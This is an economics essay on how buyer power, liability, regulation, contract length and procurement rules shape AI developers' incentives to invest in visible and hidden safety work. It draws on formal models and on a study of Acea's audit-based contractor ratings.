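The two quantities reflect different reasons a firm would pay more for a safer model. While firms are still adding safety work of their own, the developer's work saves them the cost of some of it, and n_s applies. Once the developer has done more than the firms would have done themselves, further work benefits them only by preventing accidents, and n_b applies. Both quantities grow with φ, so an increase in a developer's bargaining power never reduces its investment.

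Suppose there are 20 firms on subscriptions, data costs everyone the same, and ρ is 0.5. Then n_s = (20 × φ × 0.5)² = 100φ², the same formula as in the hold-up example. Halving the developer's bargaining power, φ, cuts its investment, n_s, to a quarter. The effect on total safety depends on how much the firms have to lose from accidents. The table compares firms with a lot to lose (k_m = 12) and firms with little to lose (k_m = 2), with β = 1.

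| Firms' own target, k_m | Developer's power, φ | Developer's investment, n | What it is worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 (none) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first pair of rows, powerful buyers make no difference to total safety, because the firms replace everything that the developer stops doing. This takes more work overall. The developer does 21 fewer units, but the 20 firms together do 60 more, since each has to do for itself what the developer had done once for all of them. In the lower rows, total safety falls because the developer had been doing more than the firms would do on their own, but it never falls below the firms' own target.

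I would not take much comfort from that floor where hidden safety work is concerned.

A travel agency can teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it cannot guard the developer's weights against theft or run the developer's tests for dangerous abilities. Firms like this cannot compensate when the developer invests less in such work.

The number of buyers matters separately from their bargaining power. With 10 firms instead of 20, the developer is paid by half as many customers for the same work, and in the example n_s again falls to a quarter. But firms with fewer competitors earn more and have more to lose, so each sets itself a higher safety target. If 10 firms became five, the target would rise by about 24% (with β = 1 and product similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). Having fewer buyers can therefore make the final product safer even though the developer does less safety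 work.

### Subscriptions, rivals and liability

Under what Tsoy calls a subscription, a firm pays a fixed fee plus the cost of the computing power its tokens use. Under token-based pricing, the developer adds its margin to the price of every token. The developer invests more under subscriptions.

This is because a charge on every token raises the cost of each booking the travel agency handles, so the agency cuts back and its rivals take some of the business. With ten firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on the same scale), each dollar of per-token margin costs a firm about $1.52 in profit. Firms therefore agree to lower fees, and the developer collects about 66 cents for every dollar it would have earned from subscriptions. At ρ = 0.5, n_s is then 43% of its level under subscriptions. This is relevant to Anthropic because most of its revenue comes from enterprises that pay by use.

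In an appendix, Tsoy argues that competition between developers lowers the fee but leaves investment unchanged. This is because a rival developer or a freely available model improves the firms' outside option by a fixed amount, as the $10 million alternative does in the hold-up example.

However, a few strong buyers with a credible newcomer to turn to could drive out a developer that weaker buyers would have kept in business. If a newcomer could enter with the same level of safety and would charge a firm its full data costs, an established developer on subscriptions makes a profit only if m × φ is greater than 1. With 20 firms and φ = 0.5, m × φ is 10 and the developer profits easily, but with four firms and φ = 0.2 it is 0.8 and the developer cannot recover its safety spending.

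In the main model, only the firms suffer when the chatbot causes harm. In another appendix, the developer is liable as well. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer only raises the fee, by enough to cover that liability. New liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents but makes the product less profitable. Investment can fall if much of the new cost is for accidents that more training would not prevent.

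Tsoy's results cover ordinary failures, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and exclude catastrophic risks. Buyers in his model know how much the developer has invested when they bargain, so the results apply only to safety work that buyers can observe. He also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, which rules out the competition between safety and capability that Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about. The buyers are identical, so his model cannot show what happens when one giant buyer bargains alongside thousands of small ones.

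### When duties on the buyer let the developer do less

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a government can make products less safe by requiring the firms that sell them to meet a minimum safety standard. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety, a downstream firm adapts it and may make it safer, and the two share the revenue in proportions they agreed beforehand.

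A simpler game in the 2025 version of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's paper shows how this happens. Revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two sides share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each side earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the firm and the developer already achieve together. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the firm will provide the whole 0.49 itself. The firm does so because it still earns slightly more by complying than by leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the firm's profit falls to about 0.005.

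In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. The harmful range is narrower when the downstream firm takes more of the revenue, so a powerful buyer is less exposed to this kind of free-riding than a weak one. If the developer's share is a fifth, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 lower safety, because the developer was contributing only 0.1 and saves little by stopping.

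In the same game without regulation, a powerful buyer reduces safety most when it takes revenue from the party that can improve safety at the lowest cost. The developer and the firm each contribute to safety in proportion to their share of revenue. If their costs are equal, total safety is 0.5 however they divide the revenue. But if safety work costs the developer half as much as it costs the firm, cutting the developer's share from a half to a fifth lowers the total from 0.75 to 0.6.

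Regulating both parties can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the firm must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither would do the extra work voluntarily, because it would bear the full cost and receive only half of the revenue. Under the rules, each can count on the other to do its part.

The published paper extends the game to products that differ in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one minimum standard backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both sides would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. They also let the two sides bargain over revenue shares after learning of the rules but before investing, and solve 49,686 versions of the game. Backfiring still occurs, but in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Rules that benefit both sides cover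 a wider range. These results show only that such outcomes are possible, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces the developer's investment, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to their use of simple quadratic costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. But the timing of the bargaining is enough to explain the difference.

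When the developer and the downstream firm agree on revenue shares beforehand, the developer can stop investing and leave the downstream firm to pay the whole cost of meeting the standard. In the example with a minimum of 0.49, stopping saves the developer 0.0625 and reduces its revenue by only 0.005.

Suppose instead, with the same quadratic costs, that the two bargain over a flat fee after the developer has invested, and that each takes half the gain. Without regulation, the developer adds 0.25 and the firm 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If a regulator sets a minimum of 0.74 and the developer stops investing, it again saves 0.0625. But the firm must then meet the minimum alone, so it will pay a fee of only about 0.096 instead of 0.25. The developer would lose about 0.154 in fees, more than it saves, so it keeps investing.

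AI developers sell both on terms that let customers leave and on terms that commit them. Anthropic's enterprise customers who are free to leave can renegotiate whenever a new model appears. They can demand better terms after Anthropic has already invested, but they can also penalize it for neglect that they notice. Customers who have signed non-cancellable contracts have given up much of that leverage. If such a customer also has a duty to make its own product safe, Anthropic may be tempted to leave more of the safety work to the customer.

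A large buyer could create the same temptation without any regulator by making it known that it will bring any model it buys up to its own standard. The remedy in Laufer and colleagues' model is a minimum level of safety work by the developer itself, which they assume a regulator can enforce. A buyer or regulator could not enforce such a minimum for safety work that nobody can prove in court without first finding some way to check that work.

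## When does a powerful buyer raise safety investment?

In the hold-up example, a developer that kept a smaller share of the gain from safety work did less of it. But the amount of safety work depends on how much of each extra dollar of gain the developer keeps, not on its total profit. A strong buyer can reduce a developer's total profit while letting it keep more of each extra dollar. If the two also expect to deal with each other for years, the buyer can punish neglect that it could not prove in court.

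### Lower profit, stronger incentive

*Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) studies suppliers that have limited capacity or whose costs rise more and more steeply with output, as an AI developer's may when chips are scarce. Suppose a developer spends $1 million to serve one customer and $4 million to serve two, and the service is worth $10 million to each customer. If the customers are separate, each negotiates as though the other's deal were settled, so each deal is treated as adding $3 million to the developer's costs. Each customer splits the remaining $7 million equally with the developer and pays $6.5 million, which leaves the developer a profit of $9 million. If the customers merge, their single deal adds the full $4 million. The merged buyer splits the remaining $16 million equally with the developer and pays $12 million, so the developer's profit falls to $8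 million.

Suppose the developer can install a system that serves each customer for $1.8 million, or $3.6 million for both. If the customers buy separately, its profit would fall from $9 million to $8.2 million, because the high cost of serving a second customer had kept the price high. With a single large buyer, its profit would rise from $8 million to $8.2 million. So the developer installs the cheaper system only if it has the large buyer.

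Inderst's lecture slides *Buyer Power* (2008) give an example closer to safety, in which a supplier can make its product useful for more purposes. A supplier that loses a large buyer has to find other uses for a lot of capacity at once, which is easier if its product is versatile. Similarly, a developer that might lose a huge customer has more reason to do the safety work that hospitals and banks look for.

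This channel requires costs that rise with volume. According to *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (2021), large and small buyers pay the same price per unit if the total gain from trade grows in proportion to the quantity sold. Inderst and Montez find that large buyers even pay more per unit when buyers' bargaining power is low enough, because size makes the buyer and the seller depend on each other.

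*Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* (Inderst and Wey, 2010) describes another channel, which works even when costs are flat. A large buyer has a better alternative to its supplier because it can spread the fixed cost of finding or building a replacement over more units. In the paper's main model, a threat to leave affects the price only if leaving would give the buyer more than half of the joint gain. The buyer then receives exactly what it would get by leaving, and the supplier keeps the rest.

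Suppose a model is worth $400 million to a buyer before any safety work, and s million dollars of safety work adds $20√s million to its value, as in the hold-up example.

| Buyer's alternative | Developer receives ($ million) | Safety spending | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too poor to matter | 200 + 10√s | 25 | 225 |
| Worth $320 million | 80 + 20√s | 100 | 180 |

The better alternative lowers the developer's profit by a fifth and quadruples its safety spending, to the level a merged company would choose.

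In the hold-up example, the buyer's alternative had no effect on spending because the two sides subtracted its value before splitting the rest. Whether that rule is realistic depends on why people settle. If they settle to avoid delay, a threat to take a worse deal elsewhere is not credible. If they settle because talks might collapse, even a poor alternative affects the split. Under that rule, the developer in the table would receive 40 + 10√s and spend only $25 million.

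Inderst and Wey find that large buyers still strengthen the incentive under the second rule if they compete with the supplier's other customers. A bank that drops a model has to compete with banks that still use it, so each improvement to the model makes leaving less attractive. A larger bank would invest more in its replacement and sell more through it, so it would lose more when its rivals' model improves. The effect disappears if the buyer has no competitors. The supplier can also invest too much, because part of its return comes from making its customers' alternatives worse.

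Total profit still matters for the decision to build a model at all. If training had cost $200 million, the developer in the first row of the table would have gone ahead and the one in the second would not. This fits fairly well with Köhler and Rammer (2012), *Buyer Power and Suppliers' Incentives to Innovate*, which finds that suppliers with powerful buyers are less likely to invest in research and development, but finds no direct effect on how much they invest. The paper also reports weak evidence that powerful buyers reduce the amount when the buyers' own market has strong technological competition. Many of the markets that AI developers sell to have such competition.

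Like the hold-up models, however, these offer no reason to do safety work that a buyer cannot see.

### A premium that a careless developer would lose

When buyers cannot see the work, a seller's incentive to do it has to come from later sales. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that sellers will maintain quality if customers pay enough above cost that losing those customers would be worse for the seller than doing the work. Rivals cannot easily undercut this premium, because customers expect sellers to cheat when they have nothing to lose. In Carl Shapiro's 1983 model, the premium is the seller's return on its reputation, which it built by selling good products at a loss until customers trusted it.

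"Relational Incentive Contracts" (Levin, 2003) applies similar reasoning to two parties who deal with each other repeatedly. A buyer might promise a bonus for unverifiable work that both sides can recognise. The developer has to believe that the buyer will pay, so the bonus cannot exceed what continuing the relationship is worth to the buyer.

The size of the necessary premium follows from a comparison of what neglect saves now and what it may cost later. Let m be the developer's yearly margin before safety costs, c the yearly cost of the safety effort and u the developer's yearly outside option. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar received next year. If the developer skips the work for a year, it saves c. With probability p, the buyer discovers the neglect and stops buying for good from the following year. The developer then loses m − c − u in every later year, which in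 today's money is

d(m − c − u) + d²(m − c − u) + … = d(m − c − u) / (1 − d)

The developer does the work if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

d p (m − c − u) / (1 − d) ≥ c

The table shows how large the yearly gain over the outside option, m − c − u, must be if the work costs $20 million a year.

| Discount factor, d | Neglect discovered with 25% probability | Neglect discovered with 5% probability |
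|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9 million | $44 million |
| 0.7 | $34 million | $171 million |
| 0.5 | $80 million | $400 million |

The discount factor d reflects both interest and the chance that the buyer will leave for reasons unrelated to safety. If that chance is 50% each year, d cannot exceed 0.5, and the necessary gain is at least nine times what it is when d is 0.9.

A buyer who never inspects but leaves after a serious failure would need to offer far more. If careful developers fail at a rate of 1% a year and careless ones at 2%, the developer must gain about $242 million a year from the relationship. The present value of that business is $2 billion, the same amount the one-off contract had to put at stake, so repeated dealing only lets the buyer spread the reward over many years.

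A powerful buyer can raise p, the chance of discovery, by employing people who know what to look for. But if it bargains m down to c + u, the developer earns no more with the buyer than without it, and so has no reason to do hidden work. At a 25% chance of discovery, the buyer has to leave the developer a premium of about $9 million a year, so the $20 million of work costs the buyer $29 million. At 5%, the same work costs it $64 million. Monitoring that raises the chance from 5% to 25% is therefore worth up to $35 million a year to the buyer.

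In a single sale, a developer has no reason to believe a strong buyer's promise of a fair share, but when sales repeat, it can respond to a broken promise by stopping its hidden safety work. A buyer who values that work at more than $29 million a year therefore has a reason to keep paying. A public buyer may also need tenders that reward past performance, because otherwise it cannot promise a careful developer any future business.

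### Which kind of buyer power helps

Baake and von Schlippenbach (2011), in *Quality Distortions in Vertical Relations*, show that the effect on hidden quality depends on where the buyer's power comes from. In their model, a supplier and a buyer deal with each other indefinitely, and each period runs in this order:

1. They agree a target quality and two sets of prices, one for goods that meet the target and one for goods that miss it.
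2. The supplier chooses its effort, which the buyer cannot see. More effort makes it more likely that the goods will meet the target.
3. The supplier alone learns whether they did, and reports the result to the buyer.
4. The buyer pays according to the report and sells the goods.
5. Consumers discover the quality, and the buyer can tell from its sales whether the supplier lied.

The buyer cannot prove that the supplier lied, because the buyer's own poor handling could also have spoiled the goods. It can only end the relationship, and in the model it always does. But if the supplier admits that the goods missed the target, the buyer pays less and continues the relationship. AI buyers could likewise pay less but keep the contract when a developer reports a bad test result. If a developer loses a contract whenever it reports a bad result, it will learn to report good results whatever the tests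 show.

Ideally, the supplier would bear the whole loss from poor quality through a lower fixed fee. This would give it the right incentive to make an effort, but also a strong temptation to lie. The supplier will tell the truth only if it has enough future profit to lose. The two firms split equally whatever they earn beyond their outside options, so a better outside option for either firm leaves the supplier with less to lose.

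When the outside options are too good, the firms have to weaken the reward for quality, and the supplier's effort falls. They partly offset this by raising the unit price the buyer pays for good goods. Consumers buy less when bad goods pass as good, so the supplier gains less from lying about quality under a per-unit payment than under a fixed fee. But the higher unit price also raises the retail price and reduces sales. The target quality first falls and can later rise above the efficient level, even though effort remains too low. A demanding standard in a contract can therefore be a sign of weak incentives.

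In Baake and von Schlippenbach's numerical example, the two firms can use the efficient contract until their outside options add up to about 0.22. Above that, they have to distort the contract, and above 0.25 they would earn more by not trading with each other. The example assumes that the firms value next period's profit at about nine-tenths of this period's. If they valued it at only two-thirds, the first threshold would be about 0.09 under the same formulas.

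A buyer's power makes the contract more efficient if it comes from the developer's poor alternatives, and less efficient if it comes from the buyer's own good alternatives. Suppose a developer and a buyer together earn $100 million a year after safety costs, and they split equally whatever exceeds the total they could earn from their alternatives. The safety work costs $20 million a year, and d is 0.9.

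| Situation | Developer's outside option | Buyer's outside option | Developer's profit | Developer's gain over its outside option | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have modest alternatives | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million | 7% |
| Developer depends on the buyer | $0 | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million | 6% |
| Buyer can switch easily | $20 million | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | 22% |

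Buyer power makes the developer poorer, whether it comes from the developer's dependence on the buyer or from the buyer's ability to switch easily. But dependence increases what the developer would lose if it were caught underinvesting in safety, while easy switching reduces that loss.

A start-up that sells almost everything to one defence ministry is in the position shown in the second row, but Anthropic is not, because it has many customers. A shortage of chips protects a developer against hold-up and also gives it less reason to fear losing a customer.

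A buyer that can switch models in a day will bargain hard, and may leave a careful developer next month for a slightly cheaper one. However, the condition for hidden effort assumes that the buyer leaves when it discovers neglect. A buyer locked into one model may complain but stay, and the developer will know this. In *The Economics of Buyer Power*, a speech at the OECD, Inderst argues that large buyers keep suppliers "on their toes" partly because they are more willing to move when a product disappoints. For hidden safety work, the best buyer can easily leave a careless developer but has little to gain from leaving a careful one. A non-cancellable contract reduces the gain from leaving a careful developer, but it also postpones any punishment for neglect until renewal.

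Buyers may not aim for this balance. In Baake and von Schlippenbach's example, each firm's profit rises with its own outside option, even though their joint profit falls. A buyer therefore has a reason to cultivate rival suppliers, even though this makes its contracts less effective.

The benefit of dependence relies on the buyer and supplier splitting the joint gain equally. If the ministry took 95% of the $80 million joint gain in the second row, the start-up would gain only $4 million a year, and the chance of discovery would have to be 56%. The model also assumes that every lie is eventually discovered and that the supplier knows its own quality. Neither is true of frontier AI, where neglect may never be discovered and a developer can honestly believe that an unsafe model is safe. Baake and von Schlippenbach also treat the agreed payments as binding. They expect incentives would be even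 weaker if the buyer could refuse to pay.

### Why small buyers leave monitoring to others

Suppose a serious failure would cost a developer's customers $5 billion in total, and safety work lowers the yearly chance of such a failure by one percentage point. The work is then worth $50 million a year to the customers. Suppose also that inspectors who could catch neglect often enough to deter it would cost $2 million a year.

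If there are 1,000 equal customers, each gains $50,000 a year from the work, so none will pay the inspectors' $2 million bill alone. They could split it at $2,000 each, but each would be better off letting the others pay. A customer that bears a tenth of the losses gains $5 million, so it would hire the inspectors even if nobody else contributed, and the other customers would get the protection free.

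Inderst and Wey note that a dominant buyer may overcome this kind of free-riding. But a few large buyers may still wait for one another to pay. If five customers each bear 5% of the losses, each would gain $2.5 million, enough to pay for the inspectors, but would prefer that one of the others paid.

Inderst suggests that large buyers may also benefit from financing part of a supplier's investment. In this example, a customer would have to bear 40% of the losses before it gained from funding the whole $20 million of safety work. It would also have to check that the developer spent the money on safety.

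Small customers also have difficulty punishing neglect. If a developer saves $20 million by neglecting safety, and a customer whose business earns it $100,000 a year finds out and quietly leaves, the developer is still far better off. The premium that Klein and Leffler described can deter a seller with many small customers from neglect only if the news spreads.

Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. If safety work costs $20 million a year and the chance of discovery is 5%, the developer needs to gain $44 million a year from the customer, which is less than 3% of that average. Any one of these customers could probably provide enough incentive by itself if it checked and were willing to leave. But if the safety measure were a delay costing $1 billion a year, the developer would need to gain about $440 million a year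 from the customer at a 25% chance of discovery. At a 5% chance, it would need $2.2 billion, roughly everything such a customer spends in a year.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a customer that buys everything a developer sells has reason to count only its own losses. Suppose the failure that costs customers $5 billion also does $45 billion of harm to other people, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack. Lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point is then worth $500 million a year to everyone together, but only $50 million to the customers. If the safeguard costs $100 million, no customer will want to pay for it. Better monitoring would not help, because the developer already does all the safety work its customers want.

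In Baake and von Schlippenbach's model, closer relationships benefit consumers because consumers discover the product's quality and buy less when it is poor. Outsiders don't buy the product, so they can't respond to poor quality by buying less.

A close relationship between a buyer and a developer can even harm people outside it. Inderst makes the general point that contracts can be efficient for the parties and still harm others. The prospect of renewal can encourage a developer to do safety work that the buyer cannot see, but it can also encourage the developer to loosen a safeguard that the buyer finds inconvenient, or to keep quiet about a break-in that would embarrass them both. A developer that depends on one customer has the most to lose by refusing such requests.

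Governments have more reason than companies to care about harm to the public, at least within their own borders. But the ministry that buys the model may care more about its own mission than about that harm, and would then give the harm less weight than the government as a whole would.

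## Which payment terms and award rules reward hidden effort?

A buyer's contract can set when it pays, what the developer owes after a failure and how easily either side can leave. The buyer can also choose how to pick the winning developer. Most payment terms depend on events that a court can recognise, so they do little to reward work that leaves no proof. Award rules are more promising because a buyer usually has to prove much less when deciding whom to buy from next.

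### Payment and liability terms

| Term | What triggers it | Effect on effort | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | A test, inspection or date named in the contract | The developer works to pass the test | The sum is too small, or the buyer keeps money the developer has earned |
| Warranty (a promise about the product or how the developer made it) | Proof that the promise was false | Rewards work that the promise describes precisely | "Reasonable testing" has no agreed meaning |
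| Indemnity (a promise to cover outsiders' claims against the buyer) | A claim by an outsider | The developer takes some account of harm to non-customers | Victims cannot trace the harm, or a cap applies |
| Liability cap | Losses above a set sum | Weakens the incentive from warranties and indemnities | The developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap |
| Termination for breach | Proof of a broken duty | Puts the remaining income at risk | The buyer cannot prove neglect |
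| Termination at will | The buyer's own decision | The buyer can act on what it saw but cannot prove | The buyer uses the threat to force the price down |

In the example from earlier sections, $20 million of safety work lowers the chance of a provable failure from 2% to 1% on a $200 million contract. If the buyer holds back a tenth of the price and keeps it after a failure, the work raises the developer's expected income by only $200,000 (0.01 × $20 million). Tying the money to an inspection works much better. If inspectors would pass 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, holding back about $33 million ($20 million / 0.6) is enough to cover the cost of the work.

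A buyer could also decide for itself whether the developer has earned the money. *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2009) studies a buyer who sees quality but cannot prove it, and who can promise a bonus or hold a deposit. As with the bonus in Levin's model, the supplier will trust the buyer with only a limited sum.

An indemnity can make a developer take account of people who are not its customers. Suppose outsiders could successfully claim $4.5 billion from the buyer after a failure. If the developer had agreed to an unlimited indemnity and had enough assets to pay it, the safety work would save it an average of $45 million in payouts (0.01 × $4.5 billion), more than the work costs. Capping the indemnity at $200 million would reduce that saving to $2 million.

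The contract can lift the liability cap when a court finds the developer negligent. Suppose courts would find negligence in half of the failures of careless developers and a tenth of those of careful ones. Damages of about $2.2 billion would then be enough to make careful testing worth its cost to the developer. A careful developer would pay $2.2 million on average, compared with $20 million if it owed $2 billion after every failure, so a risk-averse developer might accept the clause. But if judges cannot tell careful testing from careless testing, and find negligence in 30% of failures either way, the damages would have to be $6.7 billion.

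A ministry that can terminate a contract at will could cancel if its engineers saw careless testing, without having to prove it. But the developer knows that the ministry can also cancel for any other reason, which brings back the hold-up problem.

### Contract length

A buyer who cannot leave a contract early must wait until it ends to punish neglect. The developer in the previous section would do $20 million of hidden work only if it gained at least about $9 million a year from the relationship, assuming one-year contracts, a 25% yearly chance of discovery and a discount factor of 0.9. If the buyer can leave only at the end of a three-year contract, the developer must gain about $13 million a year, and with a five-year contract about $18 million.

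Calzolari and Spagnolo likewise find that a buyer should shorten the contract whenever it values quality that cannot be proved. They cite a study that found shorter contracts encouraged discretionary investment by British railway companies. Hold-up theory predicts the opposite, because a company near the end of its contract cannot be sure of keeping the return on its investment. The companies apparently cared more about winning the next contract than about losing that return.

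A customer offered Anthropic's discount for a non-cancellable contract could ask for the right to leave once a year, but it would probably lose much of the discount.

### Why the lowest bidder may be the least careful

Suppose two developers are alike except that one spends $20 million on hidden safety work. In a tender decided on price alone, the other can bid up to $20 million less and win. The careful developer must then either lose contracts or stop the safety work.

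*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) studies how a buyer should choose between suppliers when those with low costs also tend to deliver low quality. In its example, expressed in dollars, two suppliers each have costs between zero and $100 million. A supplier with costs of $20 million delivers something worth $72 million to the buyer, and one with costs of $80 million delivers something worth $192 million. The buyer doesn't know either supplier's costs.

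If the buyer takes the lowest bid and pays the second-lowest, it gains $33 million on average. It would gain the same by paying $100 million to a supplier chosen at random. By the same formulas, more competition reduces the buyer's average gain from the price tender, to $24 million with five bidders and $15 million with ten, because the cheapest of ten suppliers is likely to be very cheap and very bad.

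As a remedy, Lopomo and colleagues propose the lowball lottery auction, which sets a minimum price. If several suppliers bid the minimum, the buyer draws lots among them and pays the winner that price. Otherwise the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. With a minimum of $75 million, the buyer in the example gains about $37 million.

Under certain conditions, no other rule does better. The main condition in *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) is a single-peaked "virtual surplus", meaning that the buyer's gain, after allowing for the profit it must leave to suppliers, first rises and then falls as the supplier's cost increases. The paper adds that when quality concerns are serious, a buyer may do better to skip the auction and make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one seller after another.

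There is some evidence that low bids are a warning sign. Lopomo and colleagues cite research on Italian public works, where some tenders discard extreme bids and so choose the winner almost at random. Delays and cost overruns tended to be lower in those tenders than in tenders won by the lowest bidder.

A minimum price would help an AI buyer only if developers that charge less are less careful. A developer may charge less because its models run efficiently, and a minimum price would then waste the buyer's money. In the main model, each supplier's quality is fixed, so the minimum price selects better suppliers but does not make any of them work harder.

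### How many developers to invite

In Calzolari and Spagnolo's model, a buyer holds repeated tenders, and the suppliers' costs are different in each one. The buyer can make suppliers work harder by inviting fewer of them. Each supplier then expects to win more often and at a higher price, so it has more to lose if the buyer stops inviting it.

The table illustrates this with one tender a year. Each developer's ordinary costs vary between $100 million and $160 million, hidden safety work costs another $20 million, and the discount factor is 0.9. The buyer always notices when a developer neglects this work and never invites that developer again.

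| Developers invited | Average price if they do the work | Value to each developer of future invitations | Does skipping the work pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $160 million | $90 million | No |
| 3 | $150 million | $45 million | No |
| 4 | $144 million | $27 million | No |
| 5 | $140 million | $18 million | Yes |
| 10 | $131 million | $5 million | Yes |

If the buyer noticed neglect only half the time, it could invite at most three developers.

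In Calzolari and Spagnolo's model, the best arrangement depends on how much the unprovable quality matters. When it matters little, or there are few suppliers, the buyer should hold open tenders and pay a discretionary bonus. When it matters more, the buyer should invite a stable group of suppliers, with fewer suppliers the more quality matters. When quality is crucial, the buyer should negotiate with a single supplier and keep renewing the contract as long as the work is good. Many public bodies are not allowed to negotiate directly or pay discretionary bonuses. For them, a restricted group under threat of exclusion is almost always the best choice.

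A small group of firms that meet often can also collude. Longer contracts and larger groups make collusion harder, but they weaken the incentive to do hidden work. Calzolari and Spagnolo find cases where the buyer gains from collusion, because higher prices give each supplier more to lose.

Their example of a restricted group is Toyota, which buys from a few trusted suppliers, gives the best ones more orders and replaces those that fall short. General Motors relied more on competition, which should produce lower prices. *Competition or Compensation* (Taylor and Wiggins, 1997) treats the two approaches as alternative solutions to the same quality problem. Under the "American" system, suppliers compete for each contract, and the buyer places large orders and inspects the goods. Under the "Japanese" system, the buyer keeps returning to the same supplier, pays it a premium, places small orders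 and does not inspect the goods.

Taylor and Wiggins find that which system is better depends on how the cost of setting up an order compares with the cost of an inspection. Small orders make more sense when set-up is cheap, and paying a premium makes more sense when products are hard to inspect. Both conditions seem to hold for a customer who buys tokens as needed. However, the premium motivates a supplier only if the buyer eventually discovers bad work, and an AI developer's customer may never do so.

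### A handicap instead of exclusion

When only a few developers can build frontier models, excluding one hurts the buyer too. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2016), in *Public Procurement with Unverifiable Quality*, study a milder punishment. A supplier that delivered poor quality may still bid, but the buyer adds a handicap to its price when comparing offers. If the handicap is $25 million, a bid of $110 million counts as $135 million, and the supplier still wins if its rival bids more than $135 million.

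If two suppliers value the future enough, the buyer can get the quality it wants with a handicap larger than what a supplier saves by cutting corners ($20 million in the example). A smaller handicap has to last longer, and a very large one effectively excludes the supplier. If the threat works, the buyer never has to impose the handicap. The buyer also pays no premium for quality, because each supplier already earns a profit whenever it has the lower costs and would risk that profit by cutting corners.

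The buyer must be able to see the quality after delivery but does not need to prove it. The buyer must also stick to its rule, but a ministry that badly wants the newest model might ignore last year's handicap. Albano and colleagues assume that regulations prevent this.

Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, drop that assumption and compare the handicap with a maximum price that the buyer lowers for everyone after any supplier delivers poor quality. A maximum low enough to limit suppliers' profits from the start saves money, but it buys less quality and sometimes attracts no bids. If each of two suppliers has a 70% chance of having low costs, 9% of such tenders would attract no bids. The handicap is therefore better when both the project and its quality are very valuable, as they would be for safety work on a widely used model. But the buyer has more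 reason to abandon the arrangement under the handicap, so quality has to be worth more for the buyer's threat to be believable.

### The Acea experiment

Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome, tried a rule of this kind on the contractors who maintain its power grid. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) describe their study of the rule, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, as the first systematic evidence on such a rating system in public procurement.

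After fatal accidents at its work sites, Acea introduced new audits in October 2007. Engineers used a checklist of 136 items, from helmets and warning signs to materials and machinery, and marked items as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. A typical visit covered about 34 of them. Acea chose the sites at random each week and drew the three-person teams at random from about a dozen engineers, which made the engineers harder to bribe.

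Two months later, Acea told its contractors that the results would help decide who won future contracts. Each contractor received an index between 0 and 1, the weighted share of items it had passed over the previous 12 months. The bidder with the highest score would win:

Score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × index

The reserve price is the most that Acea would pay. Under this formula, an index 30 percentage points higher offsets a price higher by 10% of the reserve price. To give newcomers a chance, a contractor with fewer than seven audits in the past year received the average index of the bidders in the tender.

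Contractors passed about 25% of the checks before the announcement, more than 80% between the announcement and the new rule's first tender in 2010, and about 90% afterwards. On site safety, the pass rate rose from 31% before the announcement to 75% between the announcement and the new tenders, and 92% during them.

Audits alone cannot explain this, because they were already under way when the rate was 25%. Contractors also improved most on the items with the most weight in the index. Of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again. But they left gradually, and essentially all the active contractors improved. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in an earlier paper with the same title, concluded that the improvement came mainly from reduced moral hazard.

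Contractors might have neglected whatever the inspectors did not check. To test this, Andreyanov and colleagues compared blackouts, which the index did not cover, at Acea and other Italian utilities. Acea's blackouts became fewer and shorter. Leakage from its water network, which was outside the scheme, did not improve.

Acea paid almost nothing extra for the better work. Contractors first cut their prices to win contracts on which inspectors could rate them, then raised their prices again once their ratings were good. Using bids from 34 tenders under the new rule, Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that the winner offered an average discount of 26.8% on the reserve price, compared with 27% if the same contractors had competed on price alone. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Winners' profits were about 12% lower, or roughly €1,100 per tender, before subtracting what they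 spent on improving their work.

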